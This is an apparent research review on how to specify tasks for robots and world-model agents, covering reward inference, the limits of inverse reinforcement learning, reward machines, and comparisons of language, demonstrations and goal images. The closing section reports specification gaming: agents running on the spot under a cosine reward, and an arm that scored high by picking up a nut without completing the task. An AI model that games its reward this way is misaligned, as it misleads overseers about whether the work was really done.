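In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose a general way for a robot to infer what a person wants. They treat every signal the person gives the robot as a choice from a set of options. Someone who demonstrates one movement could have demonstrated another, and someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on. If people tend to choose the options that suit their wishes, the robot can infer those wishes from their choices.

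The robot needs to know the set of options C and a grounding function ψ, which turns each option into robot behaviour. Switching the robot off, for example, corresponds to whatever the robot had done so far, followed by standing still. A sentence corresponds to all the movements consistent with it. If the reward r describes what the person wants, the probability that they choose option c is

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))), summed over all options c′ in C

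The number β measures how reliably the person picks a good option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the best. If an option fits several behaviours, r(ψ(c)) is their average reward. The robot then updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

The sum in the denominator makes the robot consider what else the person could have chosen. For example, a robot that never moves obeys "Do not go into the water". But a person who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so, so the instruction is evidence that they want it to go somewhere by a dry route.

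Jeon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reward functions. A designer picks a reward function because it produces good behaviour in the situations they have tried, so it is good evidence of what they want in those situations but much weaker evidence of what they want in others.

### Three things the owner might want

Jeon and colleagues do not list goal photos among their signals, but goal photos fit the scheme easily. Suppose the kitchen has 20 places for a mug off the table, 10 of them on the shelf. The owner may be happy with the mug anywhere on the shelf, want it at one particular spot there, or just want it off the table. The robot assigns equal probability to these three wishes and, if the owner wants a particular spot, to each of the ten spots.

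The owner sends a photo of the mug at one shelf spot. If people choose at random among the places they would accept, someone who accepts any shelf spot sends this photo with probability 1/10. Someone who wants one particular spot also sends it with probability 1/10, because that is the chance that the photo shows the spot they want. Someone who accepts any place off the table sends it with probability 1/20. Suppose that people with these three wishes would say "Put the mug on the shelf" with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, respectively.

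| What the owner wants | Chance of this photo | Chance of this sentence | Belief after the photo | Belief after the sentence | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on the shelf | 1/10 | 0.8 | 40% | 73% | 76% |
| One particular shelf spot | 1/10 | 0.2 | 40% | 18% | 19% |
| Anywhere off the table | 1/20 | 0.1 | 20% | 9% | 5% |

To combine the two signals, the robot multiplies their probabilities, which gives 0.08, 0.02 and 0.005, and divides each product by the total, 0.105. The robot can't tell from the photo whether the goal is "anywhere on the shelf" or "this exact spot", so the result depends mostly on the sentence. The photo mainly makes "anywhere off the table" less likely.

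The remaining doubt doesn't matter if the spot in the photo is free, because putting the mug there satisfies all three wishes. If a jug occupies that spot, another place on the shelf has an 81% chance of being acceptable, while the windowsill has a 5% chance. The robot might reasonably use the shelf or ask.

### Photos that people do not choose at random

These figures assume that the owner chose at random among acceptable places. Suppose the photo shows the mug in an awkward corner behind the plates. Someone who would accept any shelf spot might put it there one time in 50, and someone who only wants the table clear might do so one time in 100. If a person who wants an exact spot is as likely to want this one as any other, then based on the photo alone, there is a 15% chance that the owner would accept any shelf spot, a 77% chance that they want this exact spot, and an 8% chance that they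 only want the table clear. A photo of the most convenient spot would be much weaker evidence that the owner cares about the exact place.

The decision to send a photo is also informative, because people who want an exact spot have more reason to take one. If 60% of them would send a photo, compared with 20% of everyone else, the original photo gives 22%, 67% and 11%. Jeon and colleagues call this decision a "meta-choice" and model it with the same formula, applied once to the type of signal and again to the signal itself. Because the choice of signal is informative, the robot can't always multiply the evidence from a photo and a sentence as if they were independent. An owner who has just sent a photo may add the sentence because the photo looks too specific.

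Jeon and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a person could either correct a robot's path through a grid with lava or switch the robot off. When every possible correction led through lava, the person usually switched the robot off. A robot that considered that the person could have corrected its path instead became more certain that lava was bad, and behaved better in new grids. But when the simulated person picked the type of signal at random, a robot that read meaning into the choice did considerably worse. So if the owner sends photos only because the camera is handy, the robot should infer nothing from the owner's choice to send a photo.

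### Why unlimited demonstrations still fit many rewards

When there are only three possible wishes, a little more evidence narrows them down quickly. If the owner sent a photo of the same spot on two separate days, each chosen independently, the photos alone would make it 89% likely that the owner wants an exact spot. But if the robot considers every possible reward function, many will still fit even after unlimited demonstrations.

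Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) found in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that, for any given behaviour, many different rewards make it optimal. The simplest is a constant reward, which makes every action equally good, so the demonstrated actions are optimal too. They suggested choosing the reward that best separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. This rules out the constant reward, but the demonstrations don't show that the chosen reward is the right one.

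Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much remains open under favourable conditions. Their demonstrator usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones, which is more informative than perfect behaviour because the frequencies show how much worse each action is. Suppose we know the probability π(a|s) of every action in every state, and also the rule T that says which states follow. Then for any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

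r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′), summed over next states s′

explains the behaviour perfectly. Here λ is the amount of randomness in the demonstrator's choices and γ is the discount factor. In an environment with 100 states and five actions, the reward consists of 500 numbers. The demonstrator's policy determines 400 of them, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 100 free numbers, one for each state.

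If v is zero everywhere, for example, the reward is λ log π(a|s), which is highest for whatever the demonstrator usually did. An agent with this reward copies the demonstrator's habits regardless of where the mug ends up. With another choice of v, the reward may depend only on whether the mug is on the shelf. No demonstration in that kitchen could show which of these rewards the owner had in mind.

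### The same kitchen and a different kitchen

In an unchanged kitchen this is usually harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that most common sources of evidence about rewards, including unlimited demonstrations, determine the reward well enough to find the best behaviour in the environment the evidence came from. For demonstrations, this assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least sometimes. A constant reward makes every action optimal, so it is ruled out if the demonstrator avoids any action. Under that assumption, an agent that copies habits and one that cares about the mug would act alike in the unchanged kitchen.

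Changing how actions lead to outcomes can separate them. Suppose a quick lift puts the mug on the shelf 90% of the time and knocks over the vase 10% of the time, and that the job then ends. The owner values success at 1 and a fallen vase at −5, so the quick lift is worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4

A second reward gives 0 for success and 4 for knocking over the vase during a quick lift:

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.4

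The lift has the same value under both rewards, so they predict the same behaviour. In a more cramped kitchen, a quick lift might knock over the vase half the time. It would then be worth −2 under the owner's reward but +2 under the mistaken one, so an agent using the mistaken reward would choose it.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever the new environment responds differently to an action, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give that action any expected value. The result requires that the reward can depend on the action's outcome as well as on the state and the action. Under suitable conditions, rewards that depend only on the state allow much less error. This helps somewhat when an agent scores latent states, although such a score can't express a preference about the action itself.

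*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that a reward inferred from demonstrations isn't guaranteed to work for an agent that discounts the future differently from the demonstrator. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead could have a similar problem.

Most of the imitation methods described earlier match states or visits without inferring a reward. This avoids choosing among rewards, but the agent still has to decide what to do when it can no longer reach the demonstrated states.

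### How much a world model helps

A perfect world model does not by itself remove the ambiguity, which Cao and colleagues find even though they assume that the transition rule is known. The model mainly helps by showing what else the demonstrator could have done. If it predicts that the direct route to the shelf was open and shorter, the owner's detour round the vase is evidence that they want to protect it. Without the model, the agent can't tell whether the owner avoided the direct route or had no direct route to take. However, a robot's world model describes the robot's own body, so it would not reveal whether the owner made the detour because of a stiff shoulder.

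Watching demonstrations in a different environment helps more. Each environment leaves one number per state undetermined, but different environments leave different combinations of rewards undetermined. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition under which two environments are enough. If their transition rules differ enough, the demonstrations determine the rewards except for a constant added to all of them, which usually doesn't affect behaviour.

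This condition assumes perfect knowledge of the demonstrators' policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example where small errors in that knowledge make the condition useless. An agent moves between a good state and a bad one. Its actions have no effect on where it goes in one environment and hardly any in another. The two environments satisfy the condition, but an agent that wanted the bad state would behave almost exactly like one that wanted the good state, so an inference method could recover the true reward with its sign reversed. An agent with this reversed reward would head for the wrong state in a third environment, where actions do matter. The paper therefore measures how much the environments differ, and proves that a reward recovered from two sufficiently different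 environments is reliable in any other. It also gives conditions under which one demonstrator is enough if the new environment differs only slightly.

The robot can also choose the conditions under which it watches a demonstration. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) showed that an agent free to set any transition rule needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to learn the reward as fully as possible. A household robot can't change its environment so freely, but it could ask its owner to repeat the job with the vase on the other side.

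*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies this more realistic case, in which the agent must choose from a fixed list of environments. The agent tries each in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then asks for demonstrations wherever it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. In the paper's experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The method assumes that the agent already knows which features the reward depends on and only has to learn their weights. An agent that has learned unlabelled latent states doesn't know this.

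Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity if each rules out rewards that the other allows. But most of the sources they examined leave similar ambiguities within one environment. If a robot has many recordings from one kitchen, a few from another kitchen may reduce the ambiguity more than another type of feedback from the first.

### What a goal state cannot express

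Goal states have more obvious limits. As the example of the vase showed, a photo of the end state can't rule out a careless route. It can't express wishes about order or upkeep either:

- "Show me the mug before you put it on the shelf" concerns order. The final scene is the same if the robot shows the owner the mug or goes straight to the shelf.
- "Keep the fridge door shut while I'm out" concerns upkeep. The door may already be shut, so a planner aiming at that state has nothing to do, and if it stops there it won't react when the door swings open.

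An agent can work around some of these limits by using subgoals or by replanning towards the same goal all day. The photo of the fridge is then only part of the specification, because someone has also decided how long the robot should keep comparing the door with the photo.

### What no Markov reward can express

A reward function can express many wishes of this kind, for example by penalizing every step when the fridge is open. But standard reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and sometimes the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable.

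Suppose a robot must pass two vases, and its owner doesn't mind on which side as long as it is the same side for both. Once the robot has passed the first vase, its state no longer shows which side it took. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for passing the first vase on the left or right, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards for the second. The owner wants the two matching routes to be equally good and both mixed routes to be worse. But whatever the four numbers are,

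(L₁ + R₂) + (R₁ + L₂) = (L₁ + L₂) + (R₁ + R₂)

Whatever the four rewards are, the totals for the two mixed routes add up to the same amount as the totals for the two matching routes. So if the matching routes are equally good, at least one mixed route must be at least as good as they are.

Abel and colleagues found that such tasks also occur outside contrived cases. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all of these environments, some of the sets had no matching reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. The algorithm works only for environments with finitely many states, and it needs the complete transition rule, so an accurate world model would help. Even when a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may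 be no single reward that works in all of them.

This limit is often easy to avoid. Abel and colleagues require the reward to make every acceptable policy optimal and no others. The owner of the two vases could instead reward only passing both on the left, which rules out some harmless routes but still produces acceptable behaviour. The limit matters more if the left side is sometimes blocked and the robot needs both options.

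Memory also helps, because an ordinary reward can penalise switching sides if the state records which side of a vase the robot passed on. A world model's latent state often includes some memory of earlier images, but a model trained without rewards may drop this record once it no longer helps prediction.

### Temporal logic and reward machines

Formal languages offer a more dependable way to refer to the past. Linear temporal logic builds statements about a whole sequence of states from simple facts such as "the mug is on the shelf". It adds operators for time, including ◇ ("at some point"), □ ("at every moment"), U ("until") and ○ ("at the next step"). If ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and", the owner's request becomes

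◇ mug_on_shelf ∧ □ ¬touching_vase

The formula (¬mug_on_shelf U mug_shown) ∧ ◇ mug_on_shelf means that the mug must not go on the shelf until the robot has shown it to the owner, and must get there eventually. The formula □ fridge_shut is enough to require that the fridge always stay shut.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use a small part of this language to define goals with several steps. In one example, a robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions, each with the right result, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A single goal state could not express the series or the choice. They also prove that any agent that can reliably achieve enough such goals must have learned a world model, and that this model can be recovered from the agent's choices. The proof does not cover agents that pursue only immediate results.

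A formula is either true or false of a given sequence, so lightly brushing the vase violates the owner's request just as much as smashing it. A reward machine can attach different numbers to different events. It is a small diagram of states and transitions that keeps track of how far the task has progressed. The following machine handles the mug that the owner wants to see first, with the vase rule taking precedence if two events happen at once:

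| State of the machine | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug not yet shown | Robot touches the vase | Failed | −1 |
| Mug not yet shown | Robot shows the owner the mug | Mug shown | 0 |
| Mug shown | Robot touches the vase | Failed | −1 |
| Mug shown | Mug is on the shelf | Done | 1 |

The agent bases its actions on the states of both the kitchen and the machine. The machine's state contains all the history the task requires, so the reward is Markov again. For the two vases, the machine would need one state for "passed on the left" and another for "passed on the right".

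### Connecting the symbols to the world

Neither language defines what "touching_vase" looks like. A program must decide at each step which basic facts are true, and researchers usually write this program by hand using exact information from a simulator. A robot that sees only images needs another way to connect the symbols to what it sees.

Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, learn this connection from data. They start with a fixed set of recordings in which every step has labels for the basic facts, such as whether the agent is at a red object or a triangle. They then proceed as follows:

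1. They train a classifier to predict the labels from the agent's observations.
2. Someone writes a reward machine for a new task using the same facts.
3. The agent acts, the classifier decides which facts are true, and the machine moves to its next state and gives a reward.
4. The agent learns a policy from these rewards.

The agent receives no further labels or true rewards while it practises. For long tasks with rare rewards, Li and colleagues also use the recordings to learn value functions for the basic facts. They combine these into an estimate of progress on the new task, so the agent gets some guidance before its first reward.

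Li and colleagues tested the method in a grid world seen as images and with a simulated robot. The method learned tasks whose behaviour never appeared in the recordings, while methods that learned to interpret whole task descriptions directly from the same limited data failed. This is probably because a classifier that recognises "red" and "triangle" can be reused in any task that mentions them. The agent still had to practise each task in the environment. An agent with a world model could perhaps practise in imagination, using a classifier that labels latent states, but they did not test this.

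The logic doesn't correct errors in the classifier. Suppose the classifier wrongly reports contact with the vase in 1% of steps, independently each time. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so the machine would usually mark an attempt as a failure even if the agent never touched the vase. The agent can also learn to touch the vase in ways that the classifier doesn't detect.

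Formal languages also require decisions that the owner's sentence left open. Programs can often translate everyday instructions into formulas, but "don't touch the vase" could mean □ ¬touching_vase, which forbids contact forever, or ¬touching_vase U mug_on_shelf, which forbids it only until the mug is in place. The first would stop the robot from dusting the vase next week. Whoever labels the recordings must also decide whether it counts as touching when the mug brushes the vase but the gripper does not.

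## Choosing and combining the three routes

A goal state, a demonstration and a sentence leave different parts of a task unspecified, so the best choice depends on the task. It also depends on the person specifying the task, because a specification is only useful if people can produce it correctly. Experiments in which people teach each other give some idea of what a capable learner can learn from demonstrations and from language.

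### When words teach better than examples

In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired people as teacher and learner in an online game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a figure round the screen and collect coloured shapes. Some shapes added a point and others subtracted one, but only the teacher could see which. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent the learner a chat message or replayed the round while the learner watched. At the end, the learner gave the value of eight kinds of object, which differed in colour, shape and whether they were solid or hollow.

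The first experiment, with 208 pairs, varied the difficulty of the rule. The easiest rules depended on one feature, such as colour. Harder ones combined several, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". Learners who received messages knew more of the values than learners who watched replays, and the gap grew as the rules got harder. Learners who watched replays tended to settle on a rule that was too simple.

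In the second experiment, with 284 pairs, some teachers could see which objects were valuable but not their colour, shape or filling. They had to describe positions on the screen instead, and their messages taught much less. Even with the easiest rules, these pairs scored lower than pairs who used replays. Replays worked about as well as before, because most teachers played the round as well as they could. Teachers found this easy, but with the harder rules, learners found the game more difficult than teachers did.

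When the learner is a robot, it is usually the one that lacks the features, but the effect is probably similar. The instruction "Don't touch the vase" helps only if the robot can recognise the vase. A demonstration relies less on such recognition, but the robot then has to work out the rule behind it, and people are much better at this than robots.

Words suit rules about categories of objects. Sumers and colleagues point out that people still teach dance, cooking and sport largely by demonstration, even though these activities have large specialised vocabularies. An earlier experiment, *Show or Tell?* (2020), found that many teachers who used words named the most valuable objects at once but mentioned only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless. An owner could similarly forget to mention the vase.

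Simulated agents show the same pattern as people. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), agents developed their own ways of teaching each other. Demonstrations worked better for easy tasks, and language worked better as the tasks became harder.

### What people leave out of their instructions

Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, studied how people word instructions when given no guidance. They collected 750 instructions from fifty students with no experience of robotics, who watched videos of a robot arm doing 15 tasks and wrote down how they would ask another person to do each one.

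The instructions grew less than the tasks did, averaging 9.1 words for a single movement and 15.8 for three or more. Xu and Wu checked each instruction against the actions, objects and destinations that the task required. The share that people mentioned at all fell from 95% in the shortest tasks to 74% in the longest, and the share they named directly fell from 89% to 27%. People wrote things like "put all the fruit in the bowl" and relied on the listener to work out which objects were fruit and how many movements were needed.

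Xu and Wu then tested how this affects robot policies. Instead of the students' own sentences, they used variants of each instruction that a language model had written to leave out different kinds of information. Other people could hardly tell these variants from human writing. The table shows the results for the VLA π0.5 on 120 simulated tasks, with ten attempts per instruction.

| Instruction | Example | Success |
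|---|---|---|
| Everything stated | "Pick up the banana and place it in the bowl." | 38.0% |
| References that depend on the scene | "Put the yellow fruit in the container." | 35.2% |
| Outcome instead of action | "The banana should be in the bowl." | 33.5% |
| Objects or destinations missing | "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away." | 26.9% |
| Intention only | "I want to clear the table." | 22.8% |

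The policy could usually work out which object "the yellow fruit" meant, because the object was visible in the camera image. It did much worse when neither the instruction nor the image specified the object or destination. It still succeeded in about a quarter of those attempts, perhaps because many scenes offer only a few sensible things to do.

On tasks with more than one movement, π0.5 also did worse when the instruction summarized the movements in one phrase, succeeding in 13.1% of attempts, compared with 23.5% when the instruction listed every movement. Some of the difficulty lies in carrying out a long command rather than understanding it. Another VLA, π0-FAST, succeeded in 8.2% of these tasks when it received the full list at the start and 19.5% when it received the same commands one at a time.

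These results do not transfer directly to an agent that has learned a world model without rewards. Xu and Wu tested two VLAs and a world-action model, which generates its actions together with an imagined video. All three had trained on robot recordings with short commands. A planner might do better when a command names an outcome instead of an action, since it searches for its own movements. But it would have just as much trouble with "I want to clear the table", because something has to decide where everything should go before the planner can score a rollout.

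### Showing and telling together

If a sentence and a demonstration leave out different things, giving the robot both should help. Yu and Mooney (2022) tested this early on in *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks*. Their system, DeL-TaCo, is a policy trained by behavioral cloning, without a world model. It learned 198 simulated pick-and-place tasks from 200 scripted demonstrations of each. For a new task, it receives one demonstration and one instruction.

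Yu and Mooney designed the tasks so that neither a demonstration nor an instruction would be enough alone. Suppose a demonstration shows a cup going into a red container on the left, but the containers have since changed places. The robot can't tell whether to use the red container or the one on the left. An instruction can specify which, but it may call the object a "fountain vase", a name that wasn't in the policy's training data. The demonstration shows which object that is.

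| What is new in the test tasks | Instruction only | Demonstration only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, colours and shapes | 17.1% | 20.8% | 25.8% |
| Colours and shapes | 25.4% | 20.0% | 31.6% |

Using both forms worked best in each case, and which form worked better alone depended on what was new. The gains are modest, and the figures in the second row are uncertain by about five percentage points. The success rates are also low. A robot that chose an object and a container at random and handled them without error would succeed 17% of the time. Still, adding the sentence greatly reduced the need for demonstrations, since the policy that used only demonstrations had to be trained further on 50 demonstrations of every new task to match DeL-TaCo.

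How a system combines a demonstration with an instruction also matters. An earlier method, BC-Z, trains the code for a demonstration to equal the code for its instruction. If the two codes are the same, the demonstration can't add anything to the instruction. BC-Z succeeded only 6.7% of the time in Yu and Mooney's tests. DeL-TaCo only requires a demonstration's code to be more similar to the code for its own instruction than to the codes for others, so it can hold details that the instruction lacks. GenRL and FOUNDER make clips and sentences interchangeable, which is convenient for the user but does not by itself let one supply what the other lacks.

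A single request can also mix words and pictures. *VIMA* (Jiang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) trained a policy on such prompts. The owner of the mug could write "put [photo of the mug] on the shelf without touching [photo of the vase]". The 17 kinds of task included rearranging objects to match a picture, copying a movement from a few video frames, keeping clear of a line, and using an invented word such as "dax" after seeing a picture of what it meant.

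The largest version of VIMA succeeded in 81.5% of attempts when familiar objects were in new places, 78.7% with new objects and 48.6% on new kinds of task. It had learned from 650,000 recordings of successful attempts by scripted programs that had access to the exact position of every object. Jiang and colleagues report averages over tasks, so their results show that one policy can handle all these prompts, but not which form of prompt works best or how much mixing them helps. The success rate fell only slightly when they randomly swapped words in the prompts, which could change their meaning. They attribute this robustness to the language model inside VIMA, but the policy may also have relied mostly on the pictures.

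### Editing a picture instead of taking one

To use a goal image, somebody must first produce the desired scene. *ImageInThat* (Mahadevan, Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by letting the user edit a picture of the present scene. The user drags the mug onto the shelf or clicks on a cupboard to open it, and each change adds a picture to a timeline. These pictures form a series of subgoals, which can specify an order that one final picture could not.

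Ten people described four jobs in simulated kitchens, such as sorting fruit and washing dishes, both with the system and in writing, one step at a time. Pictures took them an average of 111 seconds per job and text took 364. They left out fewer steps with pictures, 1.3 per job compared with 2.0, although total errors did not differ significantly. One participant compared writing the instructions to "playing a game of blindfolded chess", because they had to remember where everything would be after each step.

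Mahadevan and colleagues call the comparison the best case for images and the worst case for text, since the participants had to spell out every step and could not simply write "wash the dishes". The study also measured how well people could give instructions, without testing how well a robot could follow them. In a separate trial, a language model converted the edited pictures into robot commands and got seven to ten out of ten attempts right on each of four tasks. Nobody gave the pictures to a planner as goal images. Mahadevan and colleagues suspect that robot models trained on real photos would struggle with edited ones, where a mug may be the wrong size for its new position.

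### One model for goals, motions and rewards

An agent with a forward-backward (FB) representation can accept several forms of specification because it turns each of them into a task vector z. Meta Motivo uses this to control a simulated human body. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. The agent is trained once in simulation, and the user can then give the robot a pose to reach, a motion to follow or a reward function without further training. To follow a motion, the robot computes a new z at every step from the next few poses. It does not accept sentences, but RLZero's method could turn a sentence into a series of states for it to follow.

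BFM-Zero trains without a reward for any particular task, but people still shaped what it learned. Its training includes 40 recordings of human movement, each several minutes long, and a discriminator that rewards the policy for moving like the people in them. Li, Luo and colleagues also added penalties for undesirable behaviour, such as pushing a joint to its limit, which could damage the robot.

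The published measures can't be used to compare the three kinds of specification, even though one model accepts all three. The table compares two versions of that model in simulation, an idealised one that has complete information about the simulated body and one meant for the real robot.

| Specification | Measure | Idealised version | Version for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Error in joint positions over the motion (lower is better) | 1.07 | 1.10 |
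| Pose | Error in joint positions over the episode (lower is better) | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Reward function | Total reward over 500 steps (higher is better) | 299 | 222 |

Each row shows how much worse the robot performs under realistic conditions, but an error of 1.10 and a reward of 222 are on different scales. Even the first two rows can't be compared, because the error for a pose includes the time the robot spends getting into it. A fair comparison would specify the same task in each form and judge every result the same way. For example, the robot could receive "raise both arms" as a pose, a motion and a reward function, and succeed if both hands end up above its head.

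### Adding scores or setting limits

FB makes it easy to combine specifications, at least on paper. The task vector for a reward r is the average of B(s)r(s), so for two rewards

E[B(s)(r₁(s) + r₂(s))] = z₁ + z₂

Adding two task vectors is the same as adding the rewards they represent. For example, an owner could add the vector for a pose to the vector for a penalty on sudden movements. A planner can similarly combine two specifications by adding the costs they assign to each rollout.

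The difficulty is in weighting them. Suppose a goal photo gives each rollout a distance, and a model that answers questions about the future estimates the chance of touching the vase. The cost is the distance plus a weight times that chance:

| Rollout | Distance to the photo | Chance of touching the vase | Cost, weight 0.5 | Cost, weight 2 | Cost, weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the shelf | 0.1 | 30% | 0.25 | 0.70 | 15.1 |
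| Round the vase | 0.3 | 2% | 0.31 | 0.34 | 1.3 |
| Staying still | 1.0 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

With the low weight, the robot goes straight for the shelf and risks the vase, and with the high weight it doesn't move. Only the middle weight gives the behaviour the owner wants, and the owner has no obvious way to find it in advance because distances between latent states have no natural unit.

Using one specification as a limit is often better. The planner could discard every rollout with more than a 5% chance of touching the vase, then choose the remaining one closest to the photo. This also takes the robot round the vase, and an owner can understand the 5% limit. If no useful rollout meets the limit, the robot should stop and ask. However, the limit is only as reliable as the estimated probabilities.

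### What each method had to begin with

Published success rates might seem to offer another way to choose between the routes. But the methods started with very different data and help:

| Method | Source of the recordings | Role of rewards or experts | Added labels, pairs or models | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | The agent's own exploration | None | None | A reward function |
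| DINO-WM | Mainly random movement | Noisy expert recordings for Push-T | An encoder trained on unlabelled images | A goal image |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | People steering a robot arm | Human operators, but no rewards | An encoder trained on internet video | One goal image, or three for pick-and-place |
| Pathak and colleagues' rope robot | The robot's own random moves | None | No task labels | Pictures of each stage from the robot's viewpoint |
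| Demo-JEPA | A motion planner, or people steering an arm | Both carried out tasks | Paired recordings of two arms | A video of another arm |
| FB imitation | Exploration | None | Exact positions and speeds | One demonstration by the same body |
| AIME | Plan2Explore in one version | None in that version | None | A video of the same body |
| PEWAM | Robot demonstrations of other tasks | Experts throughout | Paths of the objects | A video, with the objects marked |
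| Grounded World Model | Robot demonstrations | Experts, but no rewards | A video-language model, the camera's position and a model of the arm | A sentence |
| GenRL | Exploring agents and agents training with rewards | Rewards shaped much of the data | A video-language model | A sentence or short video |
| RLZero | Mostly curiosity-driven agents | Rewards for part of the stickman's data, human movement for the humanoid | Exact states, plus video-language and image-text models | A sentence or video |
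| LAGO | Expert demonstrations and mostly random steps | 10,000 expert demonstrations | An instruction for each demonstration | A sentence |
| BFM-Zero | The agent's own practice in simulation | Human movement and penalties | Exact states in training | A pose, motion or reward function |

A high success rate may therefore reflect the recordings more than the route, and the studies also differed in how distant the goals were. These success rates are not a sound basis for ranking the three routes.

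Comparisons within one study are more useful, particularly if only the specification changes, as when PEWAM received either the objects' paths or just the last frame. Comparisons between whole systems are weaker evidence: the Grounded World Model, given a sentence as its goal, outperformed V-JEPA 2-AC, given a goal image, but their encoders also differ, so the form of the goal may not be the reason.

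The most relevant evidence for an agent that has only explored comes from Plan2Explore, AIME, FB imitation, most of RLZero's tests, DINO-WM's mazes and the rope robot, the only one of these to handle real objects.

### A procedure for choosing

No experiment has tested a complete procedure for choosing a specification. The evidence does suggest five questions to ask, in this order:

1. Is the end state enough? If any way of getting there will do, use a goal image, or a series of them if the goal is far away. If much of the picture is irrelevant, add a sentence that names what matters.
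2. Does the manner matter? A simple prohibition, such as not touching the vase, works best as a sentence or a limit on rollouts. A movement that is hard to describe calls for a demonstration.
3. Can someone show it? Steering the robot's own body is best. A video of a different body needs a method that translates the movement or tracks the objects. If the task is a rule that covers many cases, examples alone may suggest a simpler rule, so explain it in words too.
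4. Are the words grounded? Before relying on a sentence, have the robot mark the objects it refers to in a camera image. If it marks the wrong ones, give it photos of the right ones. Name every object and destination, and split long jobs into single steps.
5. What does an error cost? If the robot can easily try again, use whatever is quickest to provide. If it can't, give a second form of specification as a check, and look at the robot's intended goal or predicted movement before it starts.

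If a robot lays the table the same way every evening, showing it the end state is enough to specify the task. The owner can lay the table once, move the robot's arm to its resting position and take a photo. The robot probably can't plan the placement of several plates and glasses in one search, so the owner should take a photo after placing each object. The camera has to stay in the same place, and the lighting should be similar each evening. A misplaced fork hardly matters, so there is little reason to add demonstrations or language instructions.

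A demonstration is the natural choice for folding a tea towel. A photo of the folded towel doesn't show how the layers lie inside it. Describing each fold in words would be tedious, and the robot may not be able to identify "the far corner" once the towel has been folded over. The towel never lies in quite the same way twice, so replaying recorded movements would probably fail. The robot should instead treat the demonstration as a series of states to reach, as the rope robot did with its knot. If a fold goes wrong, it can shake out the towel and start again.

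Finally, suppose the owner wants the chipped mugs in a box by the door and the others on the shelf, with the vase left alone. A photo of the goal would cover only today's mugs. If the chipped mugs in a demonstration were all blue, the robot might learn to sort by colour. A sentence states the rule directly, but the robot's encoder may not register a small chip. The owner should therefore first ask the robot to mark the chipped mugs, and give it close-up photos if it gets them wrong. The robot should then handle one mug at a time, which keeps each instruction short. It also needs a strict limit on its chance of touching the vase, since it can't undo a breakage. Moving the vase to another room until the robot has finished would be safer still.

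## When the agent satisfies the specification but not the task

A robot with a clear specification can still score well while doing the wrong thing. The scoring method may give a bad result a high score, or the world model may predict a result that doesn't happen. The specification may describe only how a successful result looks, or the owner may have left something out. These failures have different remedies.

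### Why search finds overrated plans

Every score contains some error, and the plan with the best score tends to be one whose score is too high. Suppose a planner compares equally good plans, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. The score of a plan picked at random is correct on average. But the best of 12 scores exceeds the plan's true value by 1.63 standard deviations on average, and the best of 1,000 by 3.24. The larger search increases the overestimate without finding a better plan. Decision theorists call this effect the optimiser's curse.

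If the plans do differ in quality, the highest-scoring plan is usually good, though noise has probably raised its score too. With noise this well behaved, a larger search never lowers the expected quality of the chosen plan. A larger search can do harm if the errors are largest for unusual plans, because it reaches more of them and some will score above every plan that works. Training a policy on a flawed score has the same effect, as when FOUNDER's agents learned to run on the spot under a cosine reward.

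The most damaging errors are false positives, where the score counts a failure as a success. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on a task called Assemble-Nut, using only a VLM to detect success. The VLM's reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The VLM often classified the attempt as successful as soon as the arm had picked up the nut.

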